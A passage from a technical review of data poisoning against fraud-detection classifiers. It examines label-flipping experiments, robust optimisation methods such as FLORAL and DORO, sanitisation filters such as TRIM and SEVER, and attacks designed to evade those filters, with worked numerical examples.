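The size of the attack is just as unclear. Kure and colleagues say in one place that they flipped 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels, and in another that they flipped 5% of fraud labels. Suppose 2% of the million claims were fraudulent. If they flipped only fraud labels, they hid 1,000 frauds among the legitimate claims, which should not raise the FPR. If they flipped both kinds, they also labelled 49,000 legitimate claims as fraud, more than twice the 19,000 real frauds that kept their label. That could well cause a surge of false alarms, but it would also more than triple the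 recorded fraud rate, which an insurer would probably notice.

Another problem is that they describe poisoning the data before splitting it into training and test sets. If they did it in that order, some test labels were also false, and some of the poisoned model's correct predictions were counted as errors. This could exaggerate the damage, but with 5% of test labels flipped, a perfect model would still score 95%.

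Experiments on other data make the 22-point loss look even less likely. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a random forest trained on handwritten digits lost at most 0.75 points of accuracy with up to 20% of its labels flipped, while logistic regression lost about 7 points. The comparison is loose because digits come in ten classes and fraud data in two very unequal ones, but Kure and colleagues report about 30 times as large a loss for a random forest at a quarter of the flip rate.

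*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of models that recognise vehicles by sound, shows how little a rare class can affect overall accuracy. Trucks made up about 3% of the training data. Flipping 48 labels, or 0.5% of the total, made the model classify almost 96% of trucks as cars, yet overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Complete failure on a rare class can't lower accuracy by more than that class's share of the data. If 2% of insurance claims are fraudulent, missed fraud can account for at most 2 of the 22 points of lost accuracy. The other 20 would have to come from false alarms, which would push the FPR above 20%, but Kure and colleagues report 2.8%.

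The abstract also claims that anomaly detection and adversarial training restored accuracy by 15–20% on average, and that combining several models reduced false positives. The preprint contains no results for any defended model, on either insurance claims or image data, so no published evidence supports the claimed recovery.

Zeng and colleagues nevertheless cite the fall in recall from 88% to 47% as confirmation that random label flipping works in finance. They don't mention the conflict between the figures, and their section on data poisoning describes no other experiment on fraud data. A reader of the survey might reasonably take the number for an established result.

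### Slow poisoning and shared models

Much of the other evidence that Zeng and colleagues give on the poisoning of fraud models comes from other kinds of data. They describe an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which an attacker added a few malicious records at each round of retraining. The error rate was 0.21% after five rounds and 0.73% after ten, then reached 30% by the fifteenth. The data were synthetic points with two features, so the results are weak evidence about a bank's model. Still, a bank that watched only the first ten rounds of such an attack would have seen almost no effect. The Milan simulations covered two months of fortnightly retraining, or about four rounds, which would be too few to reveal such a late jump.

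In federated learning, where banks share model updates instead of transactions, researchers have concentrated on limiting a dishonest member's influence. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) proposes a system for banks and hospitals that combines such limits with privacy protection. Among the existing methods it reviews, Krum uses only the update closest to its neighbours, while others take the median of each parameter or drop the highest and lowest values before averaging.

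Suppose five banks send the values 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 and 5.00 for one parameter. The average is 1.10, almost entirely because of the last bank's value, while the median is 0.13. The median would not help if false disputes had reached all five banks, because every honest update would contain a similar error. It could also discard useful information from the first bank to encounter a new kind of fraud. Zeng and colleagues warn that a dishonest member can design its update to pass these checks.

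Of the four experiments below, only the insurance one was meant to make the classifier worse in general.

| Study | Attack goal | Data | Poisoning budget | FPR reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paladini and colleagues | Integrity: get thefts accepted | Real Italian bank transfers with mostly synthetic frauds | About 55 to 203 accepted thefts, at most 0.04% of records | For clean and defended detectors, but not for poisoned ones |
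| Ventura | Integrity: get thefts accepted | Bank transfers | Thefts accepted from 15 victims in up to eight weeks | Not in the summary of results |
| Biarese | Integrity: get thefts accepted | Bank transactions | Whatever thefts the detector accepts | Not in the summary of results |
| Kure and colleagues | Availability: random label flipping | One million insurance claims | 5% of labels, described in two ways | Yes, from 0.5% to 2.8%, but inconsistent with the reported accuracy |

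## How does training for the worst case work?

Paladini and colleagues defended their detectors by adding imitation thefts to the training data, which prepares a model for one kind of attack. Robust optimisation is more general. The bank specifies how its records might be wrong, finds the most damaging error for each candidate model, and picks the model that performs best in its own worst case.

In an invented example, model A makes 1,000 errors on a bank's records if all the labels are right, and 3,000 if they are wrong in the worst way the bank considers possible. Model B makes 1,200 and 1,800. Ordinary training picks A. Robust optimisation picks B, which makes 200 more errors if the labels are right but 1,200 fewer in the worst case.

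Researchers write this as a min-max problem:

Choose θ to minimise [ the maximum of Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) over all datasets D in U ]

The parameters θ and the loss ℓ are defined as in the attacker's problem earlier. The uncertainty set U lists the corruptions the model must withstand. Each D in U is one possible version of the training records, and the sum runs over the records in D.

In the attacker's problem, every change to the records produces a different model, but the inner maximum of the min-max problem changes the records while keeping the model fixed. It therefore measures how badly a given model might fit the true records, not how far an attacker could move the model.

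If the true records are in U, the model's loss on them can't exceed its worst-case loss. But this guarantee covers only the total loss on the training records, so a model can meet it and still have a high false positive rate.

### Uncertainty sets for features and labels

Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification*, apply this idea to logistic regression, SVMs and single decision trees, with separate uncertainty sets for features and labels. Both sets are easiest to explain through a record's margin:

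m = y · s

Here s is the model's raw score, before logistic regression turns it into a probability, and y is +1 for fraud and −1 for legitimate. The margin is positive if the model's prediction matches the label, and it grows as the model becomes more confident in that prediction.

In the simplest feature set, every feature of every record may be wrong by up to ρ. The worst case lowers each margin by ρ times the sum of the absolute weights. The earlier model with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 would lose 0.7 from every margin if ρ were 0.5. Training therefore favours small weights, much like regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting noise. This set suits small measurement errors but poorly describes an attacker who makes a new purchase and can choose any amount.

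The label set allows at most G wrong labels in the whole dataset, on any records. Bertsimas and colleagues write this number as Γ.

### The label-flip penalty in logistic regression

For logistic regression, the worst case over label flips has a simple form. A record with margin m has a loss of ln(1 + e^−m). Flipping its label changes the sign of the margin, so the loss becomes ln(1 + e^m). Since 1 + e^m equals e^m · (1 + e^−m), the increase is

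ln(1 + e^m) − ln(1 + e^−m) = ln(e^m) = m

A flip adds exactly the record's margin to its loss. The most damaging G flips are therefore the ones with the largest margins:

worst-case loss = Σ ln(1 + e^−m) + the sum of the G largest positive margins

The next table works this out for four records.

| Margin | Loss with recorded label | Loss with flipped label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | +3 |
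| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | +2 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | +1 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.31 | −1 |

The penalty is 3 with G = 1, 5 with G = 2 and 6 with G = 3. It stays at 6 with G = 4 because flipping the last record would reduce the loss.

The penalty discourages the model from being very confident about any small group of records. Doubling all the weights doubles the margins and therefore the penalty, so training settles on more moderate scores. If G is as large as the dataset, the best model gives every payment a 50% chance of being fraud and so cannot distinguish fraud from legitimate payments.

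### Which way should the labels flip?

A bank may want to consider only flips from legitimate to fraud. It then sums the G largest positive margins among the records labelled legitimate. If the first record in the table is a fraud and the other three are legitimate, the penalty for G = 1 falls from 3 to 2.

If an attacker has already got honest payments labelled as fraud, the bank has to consider label flips from fraud back to legitimate, not from legitimate to fraud. This is because the inner maximum starts from the recorded labels, which include the attacker's false fraud labels, and considers what the true ones might be.

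Guarding against label flips in the wrong direction could itself increase false alarms. For example, a logistic regression that ignores all features gives every payment the same score. Trained on 99,000 legitimate payments and 1,000 frauds, it estimates a 1% chance of fraud. If the bank guards against 1,000 flips from legitimate to fraud, the estimate rises to 2%. Ordinary training would produce the same estimate if an attacker had actually flipped those 1,000 labels.

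Guarding against label flips in the right direction also has problems. In the earlier poisoned-tree example, 25 false frauds and 5 honest payments shared a group with a fraud score of 83%. Suppose the bank's 100 real frauds form another group with no honest payments, and a logistic regression gives each group its own score. Suppose also that the bank guards against G flips from fraud to legitimate.

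| G | Score of the real frauds | Score of the poisoned group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close to 100% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 83% |
| 21 | 80% | 80% |
| 25 | 77% | 77% |

The real frauds have the largest margins, so the penalty lowers their score first. The poisoned group's score starts to fall only after the two scores are equal. With ordinary training, a threshold of 90% would have separated the two groups, but no threshold can separate them when G equals the true number of false labels.

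The two groups in this example share no weights. In a model whose features apply to many kinds of payment, lowering confidence on one kind also changes the scores of others, and the result could be better or worse.

In Bertsimas and colleagues' decision tree, the more common label in each final group must outnumber the other by at least 2G. In the poisoned group the difference is 20, so with any G above 10 the tree would have to merge these purchases with others. That would probably prevent the false alarms, but the same rule would also prevent the tree from forming a group made up of the first 20 known cases of a new scam.

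### Tests with noisy labels

Bertsimas and colleagues first tested their methods on artificial data. Each training sample had two clusters of 25 points and ten stray points between them with random labels. They used three quarters of the points for training and the rest for choosing settings, and repeated the experiment 2,000 times. These are the error rates for logistic regression on new points from the two clusters:

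| Method | Average error | Error at the 90th percentile of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.72% | 4.10% |
| Regularised | 2.69% | 4.04% |
| Robust to feature errors | 2.70% | 4.05% |
| Robust to label errors | 2.45% | 3.55% |
| Robust to both | 2.44% | 3.52% |

Training for robustness to label errors cut the average error by about a tenth, while regularisation hardly helped. The gain was largest in the bad runs, as one would hope from a method designed for the worst case. But nobody chose the ten labels to do damage, so the experiment tests resistance to noise and provides little evidence about resistance to an attacker.

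They then compared the methods on 75 public datasets without adding any errors. Logistic regression with label robustness was more accurate than the ordinary version on 35 of them, less accurate on 21 and tied on 19. On the two datasets that concern credit decisions, label robustness changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +0.8 points, depending on the dataset and the type of model. It lowered accuracy in four of the six comparisons.

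The paper's abstract gives larger gains, such as an average of 4.0 points for logistic regression made robust to both kinds of error. That average covers only datasets with many features and low accuracy. The researchers selected these using a rule whose coefficients they set by hand on the same 75 datasets. In this group, the gain over regularised logistic regression was 1.2 points. Under the rule, a model with 99% accuracy on its training data would need more than about 280 features to qualify. Many fraud models would probably not qualify, because accuracy is usually this high when fraud is rare.

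### FLORAL and its simulated attacker

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that the plain min-max problem prepares a model for the wrong label flips. For an SVM, the flips that raise the loss most are on records far from the boundary, where a false label is easy to spot, but flipping the records that determine the boundary does more damage. The penalty for logistic regression has the same weakness, because the largest margins also belong to records far from the boundary.

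They also object that the attacker wants a high error rate, and a high loss is only a stand-in for that. Their method, FLORAL, therefore gives the model and the attacker different goals. It trains an SVM with a curved boundary. The SVM assigns each training record a number λ between 0 and a fixed cap, and records with a large λ have the most influence on the boundary.

In each training round, a simulated attacker ranks the records by λ, picks k of the top B at random and flips their labels. FLORAL then adjusts the λ values by one small gradient step to suit the altered labels, and corrects the values to satisfy the SVM's constraints. The next round starts from the original labels with a new set of flips. The random choice keeps the training from settling too early on a poor solution.

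Bal and colleagues ran 500 rounds on Moon, a set of artificial points with two features, and 1,000 on IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative. A third test used handwritten 1s and 7s. They poisoned the training labels in advance and tested the final models on clean labels. The last column below gives the best result among the other defences in the main comparison. These defences included filters for suspicious labels and a neural network trained on altered features.

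| Data | Labels flipped | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | None | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Moon | 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Moon | 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% |
| Film reviews | 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | None | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 10% | 97.8% | 92.0% | 97.7% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 25% | 83.0% | 74.1% | 82.2% |

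FLORAL clearly beat the plain SVM on two of the datasets when an attacker flipped a quarter of the labels. Its lead over the best alternative was much smaller, except on the Moon dataset.

On the film reviews, nearly all of FLORAL's improvement over RoBERTa, a language model, came from training an SVM on RoBERTa's features rather than from the simulated attacker. A plain SVM trained on the same features came within 0.6 points of FLORAL. Bal and colleagues emphasise the comparison with RoBERTa itself, which fell to 77.2% with 40% of labels flipped.

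The test on digits also favoured FLORAL, because the researchers poisoned the labels with the same kind of attack that FLORAL trains against. A better test on Moon used alfa-tilt, which other researchers had designed to attack SVMs. With 25% of labels flipped, FLORAL reached 82.4%, the plain SVM 72.2% and the best alternative 79.1%. FLORAL therefore helps somewhat against an attack it wasn't trained on, although alfa-tilt's designers weren't trying to beat FLORAL.

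Training for the worst case works on poisoned data partly because flipping a false label makes it correct. On the Moon dataset, FLORAL's flips corrected 25–35% of the attacker's labels and left the rest in place.

Bal and colleagues mention fraud detection as a motivation but didn't test it, and applying FLORAL to rare fraud could be difficult. An SVM's constraints require the λ values in each class to add up to the same total. With 100 frauds and 9,900 legitimate payments, the average λ is therefore 99 times as large for frauds as for legitimate payments. If the simulated attacker flips 1% of labels, it picks 100 records from the 200 with the largest λ, which might include every fraud. If so, each round would relabel about half of the frauds as legitimate and a similar number of legitimate payments as fraud. A bank would probably need far fewer flips than the 1% to 25% in these experiments.

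### Preparing for new fraud can amplify poison

Distributionally robust optimisation guards against a different problem, which is that tomorrow's payments may not resemble today's. Its uncertainty set contains different mixtures of the same records. One common version is

Choose θ to minimise [ the maximum of Σ w · ℓ(θ; x, y) over all permitted weights w ]

The weights add up to 1, and no record's weight may exceed 1/(αn), where n is the number of records and α is a share the bank chooses. The worst case puts all the weight on the share α of records with the highest losses. If a new scam is rare in today's data and the model handles it badly, training gives those records more weight before the scam becomes common.

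False labels can have high losses too. Suppose 1,000 training records include 20 frauds from a new scam and 10 honest payments that an attacker has had labelled as fraud. The model fits both groups badly and the other 970 records well. With α at 5%, all the weight goes to 50 records:

| Method | Weight on the new scam | Weight on the false frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2% | 1% |
| Distributionally robust | 40% | 20% |
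| Outlier-robust, if the false frauds have the highest losses | 40% | 0% |
| Outlier-robust, if the new scam has the highest losses | 20% | 20% |

The distributionally robust method gives the attacker's records 20 times as much weight as ordinary training does. This in effect increases the attacker's poisoning budget without adding any records.

Outlier-robust versions such as DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation) are designed to prevent this. At each training step, DORO sets aside a small share of the records with the highest losses, on the assumption that they are corrupt, and gives extra weight to the worst of the rest. The last two rows of the table show what happens if it sets aside ten records and puts the weight on the next 50. If the ten are the false frauds, the bank gets the benefit without the harm. If they come from the new scam, the bank has discarded half of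 its evidence about the scam and kept all the poisoned records.

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) studied attacks that slightly alter training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen image. When they trained a network from scratch, only 8% of the poisoned images were responsible for the attack's success. Those images didn't have the highest losses, so dropping high-loss images during training removed many clean images and missed the effective poisoned ones. However, the poisoned images in this study had correct labels. An everyday purchase falsely labelled as fraud would be more likely to have a high loss, at least until the model learned to fit it.

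Protecting a classifier against future shifts can conflict with protecting it against corrupted training data, because the first gives more weight to records that fit badly and the second gives them less. A new scam and a batch of false fraud labels may both appear as a few badly fitting records marked as fraud, and a method based only on losses can't distinguish them.

Distributionally robust methods don't have to use losses in this way. If several people have labelled each record, a bank can estimate the chance that the record is really fraud and guard against errors in that estimate. This addresses false labels more directly, but most payments never get even one investigator's opinion.

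### Choosing G

Bertsimas and colleagues choose G by validation. They train models with several values and keep the one that is most accurate on records held back from training. Setting G to zero gives ordinary training, so they can include that value and drop robustness if it doesn't help. This method works less well under attack, because the held-back records may contain the same kind of false labels. A model that has learned the attacker's pattern will then score well on them, and the chosen G may be too small.

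FLORAL's results show why a bank can't just train against a strong simulated attacker to be safe. The model did better with a weak simulated attacker when the labels were clean, and with a strong one when they were heavily poisoned. The Moon results in the main comparison use the setting that performed best, and the researchers gave several of the rival defences the true share of poisoned labels. A bank would not know the best setting or the true share.

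A bank could instead base G on what an attacker could plausibly do, such as the 1,200 false fraud labels estimated earlier from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data. Another bank might set G at 1% of all that month's 5.4 million payments, or 54,000. This is about five times the number of frauds, so the worst case could relabel every fraud as legitimate.

A bank can also estimate how many flips it would take to change a classifier's decision on one payment. Gupta and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits on this number for linear classifiers. For the lower limit, they split the data into small parts, solve the problem exactly in each and add up the answers. In one dataset of handwritten digits, relabelling two training images out of thousands was enough to make a classifier read a particular 0 as a 4. But a bank can't use these limits to set G against an availability attack, because changing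 one prediction may take far fewer flips than raising the FPR for all customers.

### Computing cost and accuracy on clean data

For logistic regression, the extra work is modest. The worst-case problem remains convex, so standard methods can find the best solution without getting stuck at a local optimum. The largest dataset Bertsimas and colleagues used had about 245,000 records.

SVMs are harder because Bertsimas and colleagues' label-robust version needs two yes-or-no variables for each record, or nearly 11 million for a month of payments at the volume above. Nejati, in *Adjustable Robust Optimization Reformulations for Support Vector Machines*, cuts these variables almost in half, which would still leave more than five million, and reports much faster computation with no loss of accuracy.

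FLORAL avoids yes-or-no variables but compares every pair of training records. That means 400 million comparisons for the 20,000 film reviews, and would mean about 220 billion for the roughly 471,000 transfers in the Milan data. Storing all 220 billion at standard precision would take around 1.8 terabytes. Training on a balanced sample, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues do, would greatly reduce the number of comparisons.

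The loss of accuracy on clean data looks small in most of these experiments. FLORAL was 0.2 points less accurate than the plain SVM on Moon and 0.1 points less accurate on the digits. For a bank with 100,000 payments, though, 0.2 points is 200 more errors. The working model in the first example missed 200 frauds, so if all the new errors were missed frauds, the number missed would double.

Robust training can also fail badly on a particular dataset. On a dataset of nursery school applications, one of the 75 that Bertsimas and colleagues used, an ordinary tree was 100% accurate and the tree with label robustness was only 79.1% accurate. Validation should have prevented this by choosing G = 0, but the ordinary tree came from a different algorithm, which may explain part of the gap.

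### Boosted trees

None of these methods covers the gradient-boosted trees that do well on tabular data. *Stable Classification* (Bertsimas, Dunn and Paskov, 2022) extends robust optimisation to random forests, aiming to stop small changes in the training data from producing a very different model. Computing times on 30 datasets were comparable to those of ordinary training. The work is relevant to poisoning, but it studies instability in general, and the methods it adapts don't include boosting.

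Boosting may need the protection more, because a record that the earlier trees fit badly has a strong influence on the next one. For example, consider an honest payment that the model gives a 1% chance of fraud. With the usual loss, its influence on the next tree is 0.01 if its label is right, and 0.99 if an attacker has had it labelled as fraud. The false label therefore has 99 times as much influence as the correct one would, until the trees fit it.

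The label-flip penalty would be easy to add in principle. Adding a record's margin m to its loss gives exactly the loss it would have with the opposite label. Before growing each tree, the bank could therefore choose the G recorded frauds with the largest positive margins, flip their labels, and grow the tree on the result, choosing again for the next tree. There seems to be no published experiment with this method on fraud data. Like the logistic regression with two groups, it might reduce the model's confidence in real frauds before it affected the false ones.

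## When does removing suspicious records help, and when does it remove real fraud?

The robust methods described so far keep every record and make the model less sensitive to false ones. A bank can instead remove the records that look false and train on the rest. This works well if the false frauds look different from the real ones and the real ones clearly outnumber them. If there are as many false frauds as real ones, a filter may remove the wrong records. Even when there is little poison, a filter, like DORO, can mistake new kinds of fraud for poison and remove them.

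As in the earlier examples, a small amount of poison can be a large part of a rare class, so what matters to a filter is the corrupted share within the fraud label:

corrupted share = p ÷ (p + f)

If p is the number of false frauds and f the number of genuine ones, the share of frauds that are false is p/(p + f). In the earlier example with 100 genuine frauds, 25 false ones make this share 20%. A total of 100 false ones would make it 50%, while adding only 1% to the bank's 10,000 records.

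### Distance from the class centre

Data sanitisation means removing suspicious records before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, study five such filters. The simplest averages the features of all the records with a given label to find the centre of that class, then gives each record a score equal to its distance from the centre of its own class:

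score = ‖x − μ_y‖

Here x is the record's features and μ_y is the centre of its labelled class. The filter removes the highest-scoring records in each class, and the bank trains on what remains. A variant called the slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two centres, so it ignores features that don't help separate the classes.

Both filters assume there are too few false records to move the centre far. The earlier worked example shows what happens when there are more. In that example, legitimate payments average 0 and the 100 genuine frauds average 10, each group with a standard deviation of 2, and every false fraud is at 0. The classifier flags payments above the midpoint between the two class averages.

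| False frauds | Filter setting | Records removed from the fraud label | Threshold | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | No filter | None | 4.00 | 2.3% |
| 25 | Remove 5% of each class | 6 false | 4.20 | 1.8% |
| 25 | Remove the 25 most distant | 25 false | 5.00 | 0.6% |
| 100 | No filter | None | 2.50 | 10.6% |
| 100 | Remove 5% of each class | 10 genuine | 2.28 | 12.8% |
| 100 | Remove the 100 most distant | 50 genuine and 50 false | 2.10 | 14.7% |

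With 25 false frauds, the centre of the fraud label moves from 10 to 8. The false frauds are much further from it than nearly all the real ones, so the filter can undo the attack completely. With 100, the centre moves to 5, halfway between the two groups. The false frauds are all exactly 5 away, but half of the real frauds are further away, so the filter removes those first. These are the most blatant frauds, and removing them leaves the bank with more false alarms than it would have had without the filter.

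Koh and colleagues use the 5% setting. It exceeds their attacker's budget of at most 3% of the data, but in the rare-fraud case it removes only 6 of the 125 records labelled as fraud.

### Distance from trusted records

A bank can keep the attacker from moving the centre by calculating it from records it has checked. In the example, suppose the bank has verified a separate set of frauds, which also average 10, and 99% of them lie within about 5.2 of that average. If the bank removes every record labelled fraud that lies farther away than that, it removes all the false frauds, whether there are 25 or 100 of them.

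Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this idea on spam and handwritten digits in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018). They fitted a separate filter for each class on trusted records. One of their filters scores a new record by its distance to the fifth-nearest trusted record with the same label, and removes it if the score exceeds a chosen percentile of the trusted records' scores. The bank can set that percentile by deciding how many genuine records it is willing to lose, without guessing how much poison there is.

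The attacks optimised the features of each poisoned record. On the spam data, adding 20% poison raised the error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%. With the nearest-neighbour filter set at the 99th percentile, the error rate was 11.4% regardless of the amount of poison. On images of 1s and 7s, 20% poison raised the error rate from 3.7% to 39.1%, and a filter at the 90th percentile reduced it to 7.9%. That stricter filter also removed useful images, so the error rate on clean data rose to 4.4%.

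However, the trusted set in each test was as large as the training set: both had 200 emails in the spam test and 800 images in the digit test. A bank with that much verified data could train on it instead. The attacks were also unusually easy to detect because they were not designed to keep the poisoned records close to genuine ones.

Label flipping does less damage than these attacks if there is no filter. But Paudice and colleagues found flipped records much harder to detect, and they consider label flipping more harmful once a filter is in place. In payments, a false dispute is a kind of label flip. The purchase is real and all its features are plausible, so the record stands out only if genuine frauds look very different from honest purchases. They do in the invented example, but often don't in practice.

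Reject on Negative Impact, a defense proposed alongside the SpamBayes attack, also uses trusted data. It trains one model on the trusted records alone and another with a single candidate record added, and rejects the candidate if the second model is noticeably worse. This suits an email containing a whole dictionary, because that one email does measurable damage. But one false dispute among thousands of records would hardly change the model, so the method, which tests records one at a time, would probably accept all 25 false disputes.

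### Trimmed-loss fitting

Trimming removes the records that the model fits worst. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, developed a version called TRIM for linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a class. Its objective is

Choose θ and I to minimise Σ ℓ(θ; x, y), summed over the records in I, subject to |I| = n

I is the set of records the method keeps, and n is the number of clean records. (The full version also penalises large weights.) Robust optimisation evaluates a model on the worst version of the data it might face, whereas TRIM jointly chooses a model and the n records that fit it best.

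Trying every possible set of n records would take too long, so TRIM alternates between fitting a model and choosing which records to keep. It first fits a model to n records chosen at random. It then calculates the model's error on all the records, keeps the n with the smallest errors and fits a new model to those. A record dropped in one round can return in the next. TRIM stops when the loss no longer changes, which took a few dozen rounds at most in the experiments.

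Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on peer-to-peer loans and house prices, with poison making up 4% to 20% of the data. For the two main types of regression they report, the mean squared error with TRIM was within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data, or lower. Without a defence, the strongest attack multiplied the error by up to 155.7. For ridge regression, one of the two types, it multiplied the error on house prices by about 60. Huber regression, an older robust method designed for accidental outliers, more than tripled that error.

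The user has to tell TRIM how many records to drop. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested it with assumed poisoning rates from 0% to 10%. Some poisoned records stayed in the data when the assumed rate was too low. If it was too high, TRIM also removed clean records, sometimes ones containing information that appeared nowhere else, and the error rose again.

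The method assumes that there are fewer poisoned records than clean ones. Jagielski and colleagues prove that the best solution to the objective then fits all but p of the clean records almost as well as a clean model would, where p is the number of poisoned records. The alternating steps may not find that solution, however. With thousands of similar house sales, leaving a few out of the guarantee does little harm. But if a bank has 100 genuine frauds, the guarantee may leave out a quarter of them when there are 25 poisoned records and all of them when there are 100, even if clean records outnumber poisoned ones by 100 to 1.

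### SEVER and outlying gradients

SEVER judges a record by how it pulls on the model during training. In logistic regression, the gradient of a record's loss is

g = (P − y) · x

where P is the model's estimated chance of fraud and y is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. A purchase with a 10% chance of fraud that carries a fraud label has a gradient of −0.9 times its features, so training will try to raise the score of anything that shares them. Honest labelling mistakes pull in many directions and mostly cancel out. If 25 false frauds are all the same kind of purchase, they pull in the same direction, and their combined effect is much larger.

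In *Sever* (2018), Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues turn this into a filter that works with many types of model. The bank trains its model as usual, computes every record's gradient and subtracts the average gradient. It then finds the direction v in which the gradients vary most, and scores each record by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

score = ((g − average g) · v)²

The bank removes the highest-scoring records, retrains and repeats. In the theoretical version, it stops when the variation is small enough. In the experiments, the researchers instead removed a fixed share of the records in each of a few rounds.

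The theory assumes that the gradients of the clean records don't vary too much in any direction. If a share ε of the records is corrupted, the error grows roughly with √ε and doesn't depend on the number of features, whereas simpler filters tend to get worse as features are added.

The main test relevant to classification used the Enron emails, with 4,137 training messages and 5,116 features. The researchers attacked a linear SVM in 96 ways and reported the worst result for each defence. With 1% poison, SEVER's error was 7.34%, while the alternatives' errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. The error on clean data was 3%. One of the alternatives removed the records with the largest losses, as trimming does.

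With 3% poison, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.53%. In a few of the attacks, the model classified some of the poisoned records correctly as long as more extreme poison was in the data. Those records had zero gradients, so SEVER could detect them only after it had removed the more extreme ones. A third round of filtering brought the error on those attacks down to 7.4% or less.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also made an adjustment for unequal classes. They scored and filtered each class separately, which improved the results, and set the share to remove in each round at

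share removed = (N ÷ N_small) · (ε ÷ r)

Here N is the total number of records, N_small is the size of the smaller class, and r is the number of rounds. They reasoned that an attacker might put all the poison in the smaller class, where a quota based on the whole dataset would remove too little.

The bank has 9,900 legitimate records and 125 labelled as fraud, 25 of them falsely. Two rounds of filtering would each remove about 10% of each class. That would remove about 24 records labelled as fraud, close to the number of false labels, but also about 1,900 legitimate payments. The bank would still have plenty of legitimate payments, but the filter would remove the ones with the most unusual gradients. The model would then train on fewer examples of honest customers with unusual habits, and those customers could face more false alarms.

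### A new scam that looks like poison

Suppose the bank also has 20 genuine frauds from a new scam, in which thieves use stolen cards to buy small gift cards. These purchases look much like ordinary payments, and 60 honest customers have bought similar gift cards. The attacker has falsely disputed 25 purchases of phone credit, which 50 other customers have bought honestly. As in the earlier examples with trees, the model gives each kind of purchase its own score. Suppose too that the bank knows exactly 25 records are false.

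| | Familiar frauds | New scam (genuine frauds) | False disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records labelled fraud | 100 | 20 | 25 |
| Similar honest payments | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Fraud score before filtering | Close to 100% | 25% | 33% |
| Loss on each fraud label | Close to 0 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| SEVER score within the fraud label | Close to 0 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Fraud labels left after removing the worst 25 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
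| Fraud score after filtering | Close to 100% | 0% | 29% |

The new scam has the higher loss because more honest payments surround it, so trimming removes all 20 genuine frauds and only five of the false ones. Refitting doesn't change this, because the model now gives gift cards a score of zero and fits the 20 frauds even worse. This is the best possible solution to the trimmed objective, so the alternating steps are not at fault. SEVER's scores rank the records in the same order.

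If the bank flags every payment that scores above 20%, the unfiltered model catches the scam but also wrongly stops both kinds of honest purchase. After filtering, the bank misses the scam completely and still stops people from buying phone credit.

If there had been 100 honest purchases of phone credit instead of 50, the false disputes would have had a loss of 1.61 each, and trimming would have removed exactly the right 25 records. The filter's success depends only on how common the two kinds of purchase are among honest customers, not on whether the labels are true. Removing 45 records would remove all the poison in both cases, but it would also remove the new scam.

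Yang and colleagues, who showed on images that the most effective poison need not have the highest losses, filter in nearly the opposite way to SEVER. During training, their method uses gradients to choose representative records in each class, assigns every other record to the nearest representative, and drops any representative that has no other records assigned to it. This suits the targeted attacks they studied, in which the effective poisoned images become isolated from their class. In a bank, the method would probably keep 25 similar false disputes, because they form a group, and drop the first report of a new scam. SEVER is more likely to remove the false disputes, but it may also remove the scam reports once there are 20 victims.

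### Attacks built to pass the filters

Koh and colleagues attacked the two filters based on class centres and three others, which respectively remove records with large losses, records far from their nearest neighbours, and records that don't fit the main patterns in the features. The attacks get past all five by combining two ideas.

An attacker can evade filters by placing the poisoned records close together. A filter that looks for isolated records can then miss them because each has many neighbours. Grouping also helps against a filter that removes high-loss records, because fitting a whole cluster reduces a model's training loss more than fitting one stray record. For SVMs and logistic regression, researchers have proved that grouping the records weakens the attack little. Under the conditions of their theorem, copies of two records, one per class, can produce the same model as a more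 varied set.

The other idea is to include the filters' limits as constraints in the attacker's optimisation problem, so that the attacker searches for the most damaging records the filters would accept. Some of these attacks also first choose an inaccurate model, then create poisoned records that fit it well. Those records have low losses after training, so trimming is unlikely to remove them.

The researchers ran each attack against all five filters separately and judged it by the filter that held up best. These are their strongest results for linear SVMs with 3% poison:

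| Data | Error on clean data | Error after the attack, with the most effective filter |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogfish (animal photographs) | 1.3% | About 8% |
| Enron (email) | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| Film reviews | 11.9% | 29.2% |

Filtering still made the attacker's job harder. Existing attacks not designed to evade the filters failed, and the distance filter was essential because it limited how extreme a poisoned record could be. The loss filter worked much better when the defender trained the model differently from how the attacker expected. In most of these tests, the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, far more than a cardholder knows.

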